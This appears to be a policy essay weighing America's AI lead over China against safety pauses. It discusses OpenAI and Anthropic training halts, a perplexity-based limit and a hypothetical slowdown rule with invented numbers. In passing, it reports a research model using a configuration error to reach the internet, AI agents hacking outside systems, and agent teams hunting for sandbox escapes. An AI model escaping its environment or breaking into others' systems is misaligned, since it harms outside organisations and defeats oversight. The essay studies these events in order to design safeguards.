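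In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, models learn by trial and error. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two reasons: the Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI admitted that its stricter security had caused significant costs and delays.

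OpenAI also adopted an unusually precise rule. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule covers single activities rather than whole research programmes, but it shows that a company can specify a trigger, a deadline and an action.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, set teams of agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training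 Following Security Strengthenings*. In late September, OpenAI also shelved the release of Astra's successor because it had done worse in safety tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Exame cites.

Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after AI agents hacked outside systems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions and thought the companies still lacked serious preventive controls.

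The six-week delay that Amodei announced on 30 November was more deliberate. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no particular incident prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. It also planned to move more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

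The companies attributed all these decisions to danger or safety standards, and none to a large enough lead. At the time, most estimates put America's lead over China at four to ten months, less than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic had named in May. If a 12-month lead had been a precondition, none of the pauses would have happened. OpenAI also paused while its American rivals were close, which is evidence against the claim that a developer with a close rival can't risk slowing down at all.

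But these periods were short. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled 25 days, about 12% of a seven-month lead, and set its progress back by less than 25 days because other work continued. A company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers also has legal and commercial reasons to stop, regardless of its views on China.

Anthropic delayed training because of safety concerns, but Amodei used the lead to judge how much the company was giving up. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he called the six-week delay "substantial" compared with the short leads that American companies have over one another and over Chinese companies.

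Neither company stopped releasing frontier models. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* notes that OpenAI released version 6.2 of Astra the same month, less than two months after shelving version 6.1. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (5 November 2026). This finding is a further reason for caution about the pauses, because a company can stop several times in a year and still speed up over that year.

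Advocates of an American lead have slowed down at least once, but there is no evidence in the record that a growing lead makes them do so.

### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

Pachocki's proposal would replace ad hoc pauses with a limit agreed beforehand. One of its measures is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. In OpenAI's tests on its internal code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki says that major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. He expects more at about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be, and he hasn't said where the limit should be.

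Perplexity is easier to measure than the length of a lead, because a developer can calculate it during training without knowing anything about its rivals' unreleased models. But Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although reasoning and other later training made the models far more capable. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of that progress. Scores from different companies also aren't directly comparable, because the companies use different data and divide text into different units.

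Pachocki acknowledges most of these problems and wants to combine several measures. But his proposal has no agreed number, and no other developer had publicly accepted it when he published it. If Chinese companies refused to join, American companies that reached the limit would still have to decide how much of their lead to give up while they waited.

### Reasons for not naming a number

An advocate can reasonably decline to fix the length of a slowdown in advance, because the time needed depends on how hard safety proves to be. OpenAI could hardly have known in September that its repairs would take 11 days, because it hadn't yet found all the flaws. But that uncertainty doesn't justify leaving out what would start a slowdown or what result would end it. Pachocki gives an example of such a result, a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning, without guessing how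 many months it will take.

Another reply is that a rival could exploit an announced threshold. Suppose American companies promise to run at half speed once the measured lead reaches 12 months, and to return to full speed when it falls to eight. The true lead is nine months, but China hides its best models and appears to be 12 months behind. After the companies have run at half speed for eight months, the measured lead has fallen to eight months and the true lead to five.

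A threshold would still be useful despite this drawback. America would still be ahead, because the eight-month floor is longer than the three months that China hid. Chinese companies also lose customers when they hide models. A threshold based on danger would be harder to manipulate, since China has little influence over the results of American safety tests. OpenAI has already accepted some risk of this kind. Pachocki wrote that publishing the company's perplexity scores would show competitors more clearly where it stood, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this.

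A public threshold might reassure China. If Chinese leaders believed an American promise to slow down once the US lead reached 12 months, they would have less reason to fear that the lead would keep growing, and so less reason to act before it did.

Supporters of Amodei's ceiling can also call it a constraint, though it constrains only people who want a slowdown longer than the lead. Still, anyone who accepts the ceiling has agreed that a delay shorter than the lead would not put China ahead, and so can't reject a one-month delay on that ground. The ceiling may be lower than necessary if, as AI Futures Project argues, an American slowdown would slow China too.

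All of these replies assume that a larger lead makes caution easier. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, argued the opposite in a commentary on DeepSeek's R1 model. It said a truce makes more sense the closer the contest for a powerful military technology is, because the two countries could then obtain transformative AI at about the same time and keep the existing balance of power. If so, a country that waits for a bigger lead before negotiating may miss its best chance. However, the argument supports only an agreement, not America slowing down alone. A country that is close behind may also prefer to try to win.

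### A rule with invented numbers

An example with invented figures shows how a rule could take account of both the lead and the danger. Suppose month n of a delay removes 2/n percentage points from the risk of a disastrous accident, because researchers do the most useful work first. The same month adds 0.2n points to the risk of losing the lead, because the rival gets closer each month. Another month of delay is worthwhile as long as it removes more risk than it adds.

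| Month of delay | Accident risk removed | Risk added, present lead | Risk added, larger lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 points | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

With the present lead, a three-month slowdown is worthwhile, but a fourth month would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk while adding 0.8. If a larger lead halved the added risk, the fourth month would add only 0.4 points and be worthwhile, but a fifth would not.

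In general, if month n of a delay removes a/n points of risk and adds bn, the delay is worth extending until n reaches √(a/b). That is about 3.2 months with the present lead and 4.5 with the larger one. Because of the square root, the worthwhile delay doubles only if the added risk falls to a quarter. A country that waited for the larger lead before slowing down at all would therefore miss three useful months now to gain a fourth later. This result depends on invented formulas, but they show that a larger lead can justify more caution even if some caution is already justified without it.

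If extra time were twice as useful for safety in this example, four months would be worth spending even with the present lead. The calculation so far also treats losing the lead as being as bad as an accident. Someone who thought losing the lead was more than ten times as bad would reject even the first month, while someone who thought it was half as bad would spend four months. Sacks and Amodei may disagree about these weights, or about how much a month of safety work achieves.

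Nobody can measure either risk this precisely, so a workable rule would need events that people can observe. One imaginary version, again with invented numbers, could work as follows:

1. Independent evaluators inside each company report any unauthorised break-in by its AI systems, and government testers estimate the lead over China every quarter on private tests.
2. One confirmed break-in into an outside organisation's systems is enough to start a slowdown.
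3. Every American frontier company then stops training models more capable than its present ones.
4. A federal agency decides whether the break-in qualifies.
5. Training resumes when the evaluators confirm that the company has fixed the cause, or after three months at the latest if the lead is under 12 months, and four months if it is longer.

Under this rule, the lead affects only the maximum length of the slowdown. The Hugging Face attack would have started a slowdown in July 2026 whether America was two months or two years ahead. During the three months, American companies could have resumed only after outsiders had checked OpenAI's repairs.
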